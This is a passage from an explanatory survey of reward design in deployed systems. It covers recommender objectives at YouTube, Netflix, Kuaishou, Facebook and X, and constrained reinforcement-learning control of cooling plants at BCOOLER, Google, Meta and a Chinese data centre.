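Wu and colleagues tested this by setting V_leave to zero. Satisfaction credited to the watch page's recommendations, which appear beside a video, rose by 0.2%. But satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%, so a team that measured only the watch page would have chosen the worse version.

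YouTube also has secondary objectives, which the paper doesn't name. It states the whole problem as a constrained one: maximise J₁(π) subject to

J_k(π) ≥ β_k for each secondary objective k,

where J is again the expected return, here for each kind of reward, and β_k is the lowest acceptable level. At first the engineers handled this with a weighted sum whose weights they had fixed by hand. They found that whenever they added a feature or changed the network's design, they often had to search for new weights.

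Replacing a model can change the trade-off between objectives even if the weights stay the same, because the weights multiply predictions and the new model's predictions can have a different spread. If a secondary objective has a weight of 2 and its predictions range from 0 to 1, it can move a video's score by up to 2. If a redesigned model's predictions range from 0 to 3, the same weight can move the score by up to 6.

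YouTube fixed this by recalculating the weights during training. It occasionally promotes a random candidate to the top of the list, so the results from these videos depend less on the current policy. For each secondary objective, the system measures the correlation between the combined score and the reward the promoted videos earned. It then looks for the smallest secondary contributions that keep every correlation above a chosen minimum. If an objective's predictions double in size, halving its weight gives the same correlation, so the trade-off doesn't change.

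In one example, a change to the network's design shifted a secondary objective by 13.15% under fixed weights and by 1.46% under automatic weights. Automatic weighting is looser than a constraint that blocks an action outright. The system enforces a floor on a correlation in recent data, not on the secondary outcome itself, and individual recommendations can still trade one objective against another. Engineers still have to set the floors, which they do through live experiments.

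The live tests, which ran for weeks, gave these results on the main satisfaction metric:

| Change tested | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the network replaces the tuned formula | +0.21% | 0.04 to 0.38 |
| Model of clicking and leaving replaces a plain click prediction | +0.66% | 0.60 to 0.72 |
| Value of leaving set to zero | −0.46% | −0.49 to −0.43 |
| V_click and V_leave predicted separately, then subtracted | −0.12% | −0.18 to −0.06 |

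YouTube kept the first two changes, and the last two show what it would lose by removing parts of the system. The gain from replacing the old formula was small and could have been close to zero. A more serious limitation is that the reward and the metric come from almost the same definition of satisfaction, so a flaw in the survey model could raise both at once. The tests are therefore good evidence that the network maximises that definition, but much weaker evidence that the definition is right.

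### How Netflix revises its proxy

Netflix treats recommendation as a contextual bandit, a one-step form of reinforcement learning. The policy doesn't add up rewards from later steps, so the reward for each recommendation has to reflect whatever Netflix wants in the long run.

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, call retention, meaning whether members keep subscribing, their north star but judge it impractical as the only reward. A monthly subscriber decides whether to renew at most once a month, after seeing many recommendations. Price and free time also affect that decision, and many members would renew whatever the home page showed them. A renewal therefore tells engineers very little about whether any one recommendation was good.

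Netflix builds a proxy for long-term satisfaction from what a member does with a recommended title, such as playing it, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up. The simplest proxy is 1 for a play and 0 otherwise. Pan and colleagues consider this a strong baseline but warn that optimizing it too heavily promotes clickbait.

Some of the most useful feedback arrives late. A member may watch a few minutes of a series today and finish it weeks later. Waiting for that feedback means the policy becomes outdated and does particularly badly with new titles, but training without it means losing the best evidence. Netflix therefore trains models to predict the missing feedback from what the member has done so far, and calculates the reward from both observed and predicted feedback.

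Suppose the proxy gives 1 for a play, 3 for finishing and 2 for a thumbs-up. Two days after a member starts a series, the model predicts a 60% chance of finishing and a 20% chance of a thumbs-up. The reward for that recommendation is 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.2. The predictions improve as the member watches more.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions add no information beyond the early behaviour they come from. They use the predictions because people can reason about a reward written in terms of finishing and liking, whereas a formula made of early viewing patterns would be hard to interpret. Netflix's engineers can also check a prediction later by seeing whether the member finished the series, while YouTube's never find out how the 98% who ignored a survey would have answered it.

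To revise the proxy, engineers form a hypothesis about which behaviour indicates satisfaction, write a new proxy that includes it, train a policy on that proxy and run an A/B test against the current policy. The new proxy passes if its policy improves the live measures of long-term satisfaction. A higher score on the proxy itself isn't enough. Pan and colleagues report that models with better scores on historical data often do no better, or even do worse, in A/B tests. When this happens, they usually blame the proxy and adjust it until the model that scores better on historical data also does better in the A/B test.

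That diagnosis is plausible, because a stronger model exploits a faulty proxy more thoroughly. But a model can also do well on old data and badly in live use because a different policy generated the data, and changing the proxy doesn't address that cause. Repeatedly adjusting the proxy also risks selecting one that looks better only by luck. If engineers tested 20 proxies that made no difference, and each had a one-in-twenty chance of looking better, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

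*From Hypothesis to Member Satisfaction* (Joshi, Kohli and colleagues, 2024) describes how Netflix ranks hypotheses to narrow down which ones to test live. It uses correlations, causal estimates from ordinary usage data, and combined analysis of many past A/B tests. Past tests are especially useful because simple correlations can mislead. Members who finish more series, for example, may stay longer just because they like television. A/B tests assign versions at random, so if the versions that raised completion also tended to raise retention, completion is a more believable proxy.

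Netflix (2024) says on its technology blog that its models of past experiments are quick to fit and that it is using them to develop proxy metrics. However, Alexandre (2024), in *Learnings from scaling Causal ML at Netflix*, describes analysis of past experiments as possible but noisy, and notes that experiments are expensive and that it is often hard to use them to shift the behaviour Netflix wants to study.

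In the 2022 paper *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Google researchers looked for proxies for long-term satisfaction by comparing users who initially visited a platform equally often. They identified behaviours, such as watching a wider variety of content, that predicted which users would be visiting more often five months later, and added these to a recommender's reward. Matching users on their starting frequency removes one source of bias, but people who are already growing keener on a service may also explore more of it, so the variety may not be what makes them visit more.

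### Retention as the reward at Kuaishou

Retention is easier to use when people come back several times a day. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, made retention part of the reward. The system measures the time between a user leaving and returning, and the policy is trained to minimise the discounted sum of these gaps over many visits.

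The policy sets the weights used to rank videos. Eight models predict how a user will respond to each video, including how long they will watch and whether they will like it, follow its maker or comment. At every request, the policy chooses eight numbers between 0 and 4 to multiply those predictions by, and the user gets the six videos with the highest totals. The policy learns to set these weights for each user, while other companies fix them by hand.

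Cai and colleagues dealt with three faults in the return time as a training signal:

- **Noise.** Events outside the app affect when people return. The engineers divide the actual gap by an estimate of the expected gap and cap the result at 3. A user who returns after 5 hours when the estimate was 10 scores 0.5, and lower is better.
- **Differences between users.** Heavy users come back quickly whatever they see, so the engineers trained one policy for them and another for light users.
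- **Delay.** The signal arrives hours or days later and only once per visit. To speed up learning, the engineers added an immediate reward for watch time and interactions, along with a bonus for unfamiliar situations.

The immediate reward adds seconds watched to the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, so one comment counts as much as one second of viewing. The policy's objective gives retention and the immediate rewards a weight of 1.0 each. But the retention term is a ratio that can't exceed 3 for any visit, while the immediate rewards include seconds of viewing, which could easily run into the hundreds. The paper doesn't mention putting them on a common scale. If they weren't rescaled, watch time may have had far more influence than the weights suggest.

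In a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, users came back after an average of 2.036 days with an automated search over fixed weights, 1.961 days with a version that learned from return time alone, and 1.892 days with the full method. In a live test against the same kind of search, users of the full method were opening the app 0.45% more often after 100 days, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. The share of users returning the next day was up 0.053%, and the share returning a week later was up 0.063%. Cai and colleagues say changes of 0.01% in retention are statistically significant at this scale.

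Much of the gain came between days 80 and 100, after a slow rise, and the paper doesn't explain the jump. A month-long test like the one for the survey reward would have missed most of the gain. Saurabh Gupta and Gaurav Chakravorty discussed how long a period a reward should cover in a talk at QCon San Francisco (2024), a software conference. They said a reward covering a short period is easier to trace to particular content, while one covering a longer period is more closely related to the final goal. They recommended trying several lengths.

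A Netflix member who renews has decided that the service is worth another month's money, but someone who reopens a free app after 20 minutes may have enjoyed it or may just be in the habit. Kuaishou's reward is the same in both cases, and the live results include no survey answers that could distinguish them.

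## Points for likes, replies and reactions at Facebook and X

Facebook and X, like Kuaishou, rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted user actions, but their engineers set the weights by hand. Neither ranker is strictly reinforcement learning, but the public record of who changed the weights and why is unusually detailed. For Facebook, most of that record comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked in 2021. X has published its code.

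### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, introduced a new ranking goal called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Gizmodo, which published some of the leaked documents, says he presented it as a way to prioritise personal connections. There was probably a commercial motive too, since, as *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* notes, users had been engaging less. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported the points behind the score:

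| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on how the people involved were connected, for example as friends or as members of the same group.

Facebook chose the first set of weights quickly. In an internal note from 21 December 2017, quoted by CNN, someone at Facebook asked how "rigorous research and science" could settle the weight of a like against a comment "in a little over one month". A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI came out of a good deal of internal and external research, and that the company tested several versions before launch. Both accounts can be true. A few weeks of A/B testing can show how users respond to different weights, but not how publishers will change what they write once everyone has the winning version,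 because most of their readers still have the old feed during the test.

According to The Wall Street Journal, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, which drew the comments and reactions that the score rewarded. A team of data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, citing complaints from Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed. Researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

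Part of the trouble with reshares came from the downstream MSI term, which gave a post credit for the activity it was likely to cause after a user reshared it. Facebook removed it for civic and health posts in 2020. In a leaked note, Facebook staff proposed removing it for all content, because the program that identified civic posts missed many of them in countries the company considered at risk. They cited "proven effects on misinformation", though a colleague pointed out that the linked evidence on long reshare chains covered only the United States.

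The team planned to judge the removal partly by its effect on growth metrics, including MSI itself. That makes a faulty score hard to repair, because any repair that works is likely to lower the score. The Wall Street Journal reports that Zuckerberg was unwilling to remove the term more widely if that would materially reduce MSI.

Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that MSI was meant to favour posts that inspire interactions between family and friends, and that the company kept refining it using research and user feedback, according to the Brazilian news outlet Canal Meio. The changes to the angry reaction support his claim about refinement, though they took three years.

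### Cutting the weight of anger

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions in 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. In 2017 it made each of them worth five likes, according to the leaked documents reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). There was a reasonable case for this, since people use the emojis less often than the like button and an emoji may therefore be a stronger sign of interest. But The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes a staff member who warned early on that the feed could end up with a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", and that the change might let in more spam and clickbait.

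In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material, a finding that the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* also describes. Staff proposed giving the reactions different weights that year, but the company kept them equal. Merrill and Oremus give the sequence of cuts, in likes per reaction:

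| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

After the last cut to the angry reaction's weight, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the platform didn't change. Merrill and Oremus don't give the size of these effects. Facebook also adjusted other signals in the same period, such as no longer counting one-character comments, so the cut may not explain all of these changes. Still, the finding on activity matters because fear of losing engagement was a large part of the case for leaving the weights alone.

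A ranker compares individual posts, so the five-point rule helped a post that mostly provoked anger, however much love other posts received. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the rule did far more for posts people loved, because people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". This is true of the total, but not of every post.

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a family photo, a 2% chance of reacting with love and a 1% chance of writing a significant comment. For a political post, the chances are 5% for a like, 8% for an angry reaction and 1% for a comment. Using the 2018 points and ignoring the multipliers, the scores are

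photo: 0.20 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.60

political post: 0.05 × 1 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.75.

If engineers lower only the angry weight, from 5 to 3, the political post's score drops to 0.59 and the photo comes first. Facebook's first actual cut, to 4 for every reaction, would have left the political post ahead, 0.67 to 0.58. The cut to 1.5 would have put the photo ahead, 0.53 to 0.47.

Posts that make people angry can still rank highly when the angry reaction has a weight of zero, because angry people also write comments, which earn more points. If the political post had a 2% chance of a comment instead of 1%, it would score 0.65 with no credit for anger, against 0.54 for the photo under the September 2020 reaction weights.

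### The weights X has published

Twitter released much of its recommendation code in March 2023 and became X that July. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the release as the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. X published a new set of weights in August 2026.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
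|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | not listed |
| Share by copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 figures come from *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, and the later ones from Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. For 2023, *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives a reply 27 times the weight of a repost instead of 13.5. Twitter most likely halved the weight soon after publishing it, since Landian News and the Knight Institute mention an early revision of the file.

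In the weights X released in August 2026, a report has a weight of -234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. As Antipov explains, the report weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. Many readers misunderstood this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, so X's engineers added a correction as a comment in the code the day after the release. The probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. At exactly a thousandth, the report term would subtract 0.234 for every 0.5 that the like term adds, so it's the smaller of the two for an average post. It matters more for unusual posts, since a one-in-500 chance of a report subtracts 0.47 points, almost as much as a certain like would add.

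*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code, lists several adjustments X makes to the weighted sum to get the final score. For example, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and cuts the score of an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5% of its original value.

### What the code releases leave out

X has disclosed much more in some releases than in others. In January 2026 the company published code for a new ranker, Phoenix, which uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. *X just open sourced its algorithm* quotes the claim that X had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". This claim was about the inputs to the predictions. Engineers still chose how much each predicted action was worth, and the release omitted those numbers. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win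 for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said it gave only a pretence of transparency.

xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) documents a May release that added a ranking pipeline outsiders could run. The August release went much further, adding the weights, the filtering rules and the code X uses to train Phoenix. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said people would be "fairly shocked" at what the company was releasing. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists the main omissions, including the live Phoenix model's trained parameters, the advertising auction and several cut-offs for the safety rules.

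Outsiders can therefore work out how changing a weight would affect an invented post, as in the Facebook example, but they can't reproduce a real user's feed without the live model's predictions. They also have to trust that X's servers use the published weights. Even so, X has disclosed more than Facebook. EU law requires Facebook's parent company, Meta, to outline how its ranking works, and Meta publishes an explanation of the steps and kinds of signals, but not the weights.

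X has kept updating the public code, so people can follow the tuning as it happens. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, a user who reviews each release with the help of a language model, recorded the weight on "not interested". The weight went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in September, −52.27 and then −53.07 over the next two months, and −55.72 in December. The first two changes each made the penalty exactly 10% larger, which looks more like manual adjustment by engineers than the output of a fitted model.

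Whether X made the penalty for "not interested" harsher depends on which action it is compared with. Mick reads the series as a growing penalty, but the weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79. It rose from 8.6 to 11.1 shares by direct message, whose weight stayed at 5 points.

The December code also includes labels for posts that fish for replies, and a statement that such posts earn no points for predicted replies. But the switch that would apply this in the final ranking isn't public, so Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was live.

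### Angry replies and time spent reading

X has had much the same trouble with replies as Facebook had with comments. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts written to provoke anger) in people's feeds, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. X responded by raising the reply weight only for original posts by people whom the viewer follows and who follow the viewer back. Bier called this a 15-fold boost, but the published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes it four times as large.

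Taking account of how people are connected makes a stranger's provocative post less likely to outrank a friend's, but the provocative post still earns 5 points for each predicted reply, even if the reply is angry. Facebook's 2018 score also considered these connections, and publishers still found that provoking outrage helped their posts do well.

X is also giving more weight to attention. The Knight Institute praised the 2023 formula for apparently ignoring whether a user pauses over a post, because people stare at trashy content they would never choose to share. By August 2026, the formula gave 0.004 points for each second a user was expected to spend on a post. If those seconds enter the sum unscaled, ten extra seconds add as much to the score as an increase of eight percentage points in the chance of a like. In October, X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company was building models to better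 predict how long users view posts and whether they finish reading them (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026).

### Signals other than engagement

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) gathered public evidence on alternatives to engagement signals after a day-long workshop with people from industry and universities. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, which helps explain why companies are slow to give it up. But adding other signals can improve retention further. Measures of a post's quality and surveys about particular items, such as YouTube's, have the best support. Another promising signal is diverse engagement, meaning approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

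Buttons that let users control their feed did less well because few people use them, although the answers they collect match surveys and quality measures well. Cunningham and colleagues also found that ranking changes can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but rarely shift well-being or polarisation enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. A company that relies on A/B tests may therefore never detect harm to those outcomes.

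In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's feed in 2023 and found that it amplified angry political posts that users said they didn't prefer. Ranking the same posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility but also tended to favour posts from the user's own political side.

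A 2023 experiment on X measured how a feed affects its users over time, which neither of the results above does. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Nature Asia reports that those with the algorithmic feed used X more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views, perhaps because they kept following the accounts they had found. The experiment compared two whole feeds, so it can't show which weights were responsible.

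Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed one objective at a time in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. Before the 2024 US election, they gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that used a language model to look for posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. People felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale when the posts were moved down, and about two points colder when they were moved up. The effect was small, but it came from reordering posts that X had already selected, without the company's cooperation. Publishers had no reason to adapt to an extension that so few of their readers used, so the experiment does not show how they would respond if X adopted the same objective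 for everyone.

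## Cooling plants that save energy within operators' limits

Engineers can measure a cooling plant's energy use directly with a meter, so the reward can be very short, whereas Facebook and YouTube had to work out which clicks and replies stood for a good experience. The difficulty in cooling is everything the system mustn't do while it saves energy, such as letting the water get too warm or wearing out machines by switching them on and off.

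*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how a team from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building control systems, handled those limits. Their system, BCOOLER, ran the cooling plants at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

### A reward with one term

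Cooling plants chill water, which cools the air indoors. Machines called chillers take heat out of the water, cooling towers release the heat outside, and pumps move water between them. In most plants, hand-written rules determine which machines run and the target values, called setpoints, for each one.

Every five minutes BCOOLER reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 values, such as chiller temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps. The reward for each step is

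r = −(energy the plant used in those five minutes).

Everything else is a constraint, with 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. An action limit might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42°F, and BCOOLER can always meet it by never proposing a higher setpoint. A reading limit might require the supply water to stay at or below 45°F. The water's temperature also depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building, so BCOOLER can only predict whether an action will keep it within the limit.

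BCOOLER scores each action by the plant's predicted average power use over the next 15 minutes, without discounting. Luo and colleagues chose a fixed period partly because facility managers find it easier to understand than a discount factor. But such a short period doesn't capture slower effects. For example, chillers mustn't switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the engineers wrote separate rules for how many to run. They left the order in which chillers start to the existing controls, because its effects take weeks to appear.

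### Choosing an action

Each decision has to be ready within a minute and takes four steps:

1. BCOOLER lists possible combinations of settings, dropping any that break an action limit. A coarse grid without limits would give about 10 million combinations, and the limits reduce this to about 100,000.
2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use for each combination and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading will reach. The average of the ten is the prediction, and their standard deviation is a measure of uncertainty.
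3. BCOOLER discards every action for which the prediction, made worse by one standard deviation, breaks a reading limit.
4. From the rest it usually picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use plus one standard deviation. In 5% of decisions it explores instead, picking at random but favouring actions that might turn out to be very efficient.

Suppose four actions remain after the first step, and the water must not exceed 45°F:

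| Action | Power, kW | Highest water temperature, °F | Temperature with margin | Power with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 ± 5 | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 45.3 | discarded |
| B | 290 ± 12 | 44.2 ± 0.3 | 44.5 | 302 |
| C | 295 ± 3 | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 44.8 | 298 |
| D | 310 ± 2 | 43.5 ± 0.2 | 43.7 | 312 |

BCOOLER would normally choose C. When exploring, it subtracts the uncertainty from the power instead of adding it, so B, at 278 kW, looks best and is the most likely choice. If the third step leaves no options, the plant goes back to its old rules.

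### Why the limits stayed out of the reward

The usual alternative is to add a penalty to the reward for each broken limit. Luo and colleagues rejected this because they found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" from the people who ran the buildings. A facility manager can judge whether a situation is acceptable, but it is much harder to say how many kilowatt-hours of extra energy use would be as bad as water that is half a degree too warm for ten minutes. Each of the 24 limits on readings would need its own penalty value.

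BCOOLER's engineers couldn't guarantee that future readings would stay within limits, because nobody controls the weather. Small violations were tolerable, so they designed BCOOLER to stay within the limits as long as its predictions are correct, and made manual adjustments when that wasn't enough. These limits are kept outside the reward, as are some of the risk limits at trading firms.

Engineers using this approach must still choose the size of the safety margin, which trades energy savings against risk. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution and the networks' disagreement captured all the uncertainty, an action at the edge of the margin would break the limit about 16% of the time. Doubling the margin would cut that to about 2% but rule out more efficient actions. Even so, one margin is much easier to set and explain than 24 weights.

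### Limits that nobody had written down

Facility managers had never needed to write their limits as inequalities, and some turned out to be complicated. One had the form

temperature ≤ min(cap, target + 3),

where the target itself varied with another reading. Suppose the target falls from 48°F to 42°F as the outdoor temperature rises from 60°F to 80°F. At 70°F outdoors the target is 45°F, so the limit is 48°F unless the cap is lower.

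The engineers, Trane and the managers drew up the list of limits before the trials, but had to revise it because some combinations left no permitted action. When BCOOLER stopped producing recommendations, the engineers traced the conflict and worked out with Trane which limits the building needed.

They also regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old controller. Several times, the limits had stopped BCOOLER from choosing an action that the old controller had taken, so the team relaxed those limits. In one trial, both controllers broke some reading limits at broadly similar rates. Luo and colleagues concluded that the team had set some of these limits too tightly, and worked with Trane to correct them.

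All of these signs point to limits that are too strict. A missing limit is harder to find, because BCOOLER can do what the limit should forbid without triggering any warning, so someone has to notice that the plant is running badly. Both the engineers and the building-control provider could therefore switch BCOOLER off whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and only Trane could switch it back on. The plant also returned to its old rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance.

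Whether a limit is actually met also depends on the accuracy of the sensor used to check it. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where a 45°F limit applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F in the main pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement because the old controller didn't correct for the difference. But if the main sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the same behaviour would have sent overly warm water to the building while every limit appeared to be met.

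### Unit tests before deployment

The old rules had kept many settings constant, so the early models could predict energy use well from the weather and the building's load without using the actions. Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal this fault, but it made the models useless for choosing between actions, because they predicted much the same energy use for all of them.

The engineers caught this with unit tests, which are small automatic checks. Each test takes a recorded situation, changes one action and compares the resulting change in the model's prediction with the change expected from expert knowledge and past data. For example, running two chillers instead of one uses more energy at a load of about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW) but less at 800 tons. A good model should reproduce both effects.

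The team collected a few dozen relationships like this and combined them into one score:

score = average of |predicted change − expected change| ÷ a scaling factor.

The scaling factor stops relationships with large values from dominating the average. Suppose switching off a second chiller should save 60 kW, but the model predicts 10 kW, and the scaling factor is 25 kW. The error is the 50 kW difference divided by 25 kW, or 2.

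This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve it, the engineers gave each group of predictions only the most relevant inputs. They also trained only on BCOOLER's own data, even though they had about ten times as much from the old controller. Some of these changes increased ordinary prediction errors, but the engineers accepted that to get a model that captured the effects of actions.

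The tests rely on what experts already believe, so a model that learned a real but unexpected effect could fail them. The team also couldn't check whether models with better scores saved more energy, because comparing two models on a live plant would have taken too long. The tests are still well justified, because they exposed a fault that would have made the controller nearly useless.

### Alternating-day trials

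Weather and occupancy strongly affect how much energy a building uses. To separate their effects from the controller's, the team alternated daily between BCOOLER and the old rules for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each switch, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the controllers within each group.

BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the old rules at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. The comparison was demanding because engineers had tuned the old rules before the trials. BCOOLER saved some of this energy by running the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, which let the chillers use less power. Its reward covered the whole plant, whereas a reward for low tower energy alone would have discouraged this.

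The savings grew during the trials. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather may all have contributed, but they can't say how much each mattered. BCOOLER also saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the machines had little spare capacity. The trials took place between the hottest and coldest seasons, so the savings over a full year could differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the results as two live field experiments, not as evidence of a lasting rollout.

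### Google's layers of checks

BCOOLER grew out of a system that Google built for its own data centres. From 2016, that system recommended settings and operators applied them by hand, which they found too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google then let the system control the cooling directly.

The *Survey* doesn't count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a primary source showing that Google wasn't using predictive control, which plans ahead with a model. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to Google's, which gives the reinforcement learning label some support. The distinction matters little here because BCOOLER itself looks only 15 minutes ahead.

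Google's system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and looks for the actions predicted to use the least energy within its safety limits. It rejects actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against a list of limits that the operators wrote. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. A bug in the cloud software therefore can't cause a dangerous action unless the local check also fails, but neither check would catch an action that broke a limit missing from both lists.

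Other protections work while the system is running. Google monitors it continuously and keeps the cloud program in constant contact with the plant. If the system breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. The older rules remain available, and operators can take over at any time.

Savings rose from 12% when autonomous control began to about 30% nine months later, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Google compared energy use per unit of cooling with the period before AI control. This is a weaker comparison than BCOOLER's alternating days, because any other improvement at the sites during those months could have added to the measured savings.

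Google had also restricted the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability, and planned to widen the range later. The engineers could thus adjust the balance between savings and reliability by moving the system's limits, without changing what the reward measured.

### Meta's simulated data centre

Many of Meta's data centres cool servers with outside air. The company's engineers used a simulator to train a controller that chooses how much air the fans supply, while the permitted ranges for temperature and humidity stay fixed. Less airflow saves fan energy, and it also saves water when the air needs cooling or humidifying.

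Meta describes the reward only in words, as efficiency in energy or water use. Meta also wants to limit the temperature rise in the cold aisle, the passage from which servers draw air, or to keep the air pressure there higher than on the hot side so that hot air doesn't leak back. Without a formula, outsiders can't tell whether an action that breaks these conditions is ruled out or only reduces the reward. They also can't tell how much energy Meta would use to save a litre of water.

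Training starts from a real past situation. The program tries different airflow settings, and the simulator predicts the resulting conditions and reward for each. The policy then learns from the settings that scored best. Unlike historical logs, the simulator can also cover weather that a site has never had. But the policy may learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics, as the running robot Half-Cheetah did.

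In a pilot that began in 2021, the controller cut supply fans' energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%, while temperatures stayed within the required range. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of fan speed, so a 20% saving requires only about a 7% reduction in speed. Meta has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), though most of its newest AI data centres use liquid cooling.

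### A reward with temperature penalties

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) included the temperature limits in the reward. Their system controlled air-cooling units in two server rooms at a commercial data centre in China. Each unit blows air cooled by chilled water, and the policy sets its fan speed and how far its water valve opens. The researchers had no simulator, so the policy learned from 15 to 20 months of the old controllers' records.

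The reward is

r = r₀ − β₁Σf³ − β₂Σln(1 + e^(T − 25)) − β₃Σv − β₄Σln(1 + e^(L − ρ)).

Here f is a unit's fan speed, v is its valve opening, L is the temperature of the air leaving it, and ρ is the limit on L. T is the temperature at a cold-aisle sensor, which should stay below 25°C. The sums cover all the units or sensors. The fan term reflects that fan power rises with the cube of speed, and the valve term is a rough proxy for the energy used elsewhere to supply cold water. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive and doesn't affect which policy is best, because the task never ends.

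The logarithms make the penalties gradual. For one cold-aisle sensor, the penalty before weighting is about 0.007 at 20°C, 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.1 at 27°C. The penalty therefore rises with temperature even below the limit, though energy savings can outweigh this or any other penalty.

Zhan and colleagues divided each of the reward's four terms by its average in the historical data, so that all four had a similar scale and nobody had to decide how much a degree of overheating should count. This is quick, but it makes the penalty for overheating depend on how cautious the old controller was. A reading of 25°C would incur about 100 times the average temperature penalty if the old controller had kept every sensor at 20°C, but only about twice the average if it had kept them at 24°C.

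These examples assume temperatures in degrees. The researchers rescaled their data before training, mapping temperatures of 1°C to 40°C onto 0 to 1. If they calculated the penalty from the rescaled readings, a rise from 20°C to 25°C would increase it by only about 10%, a very weak deterrent.

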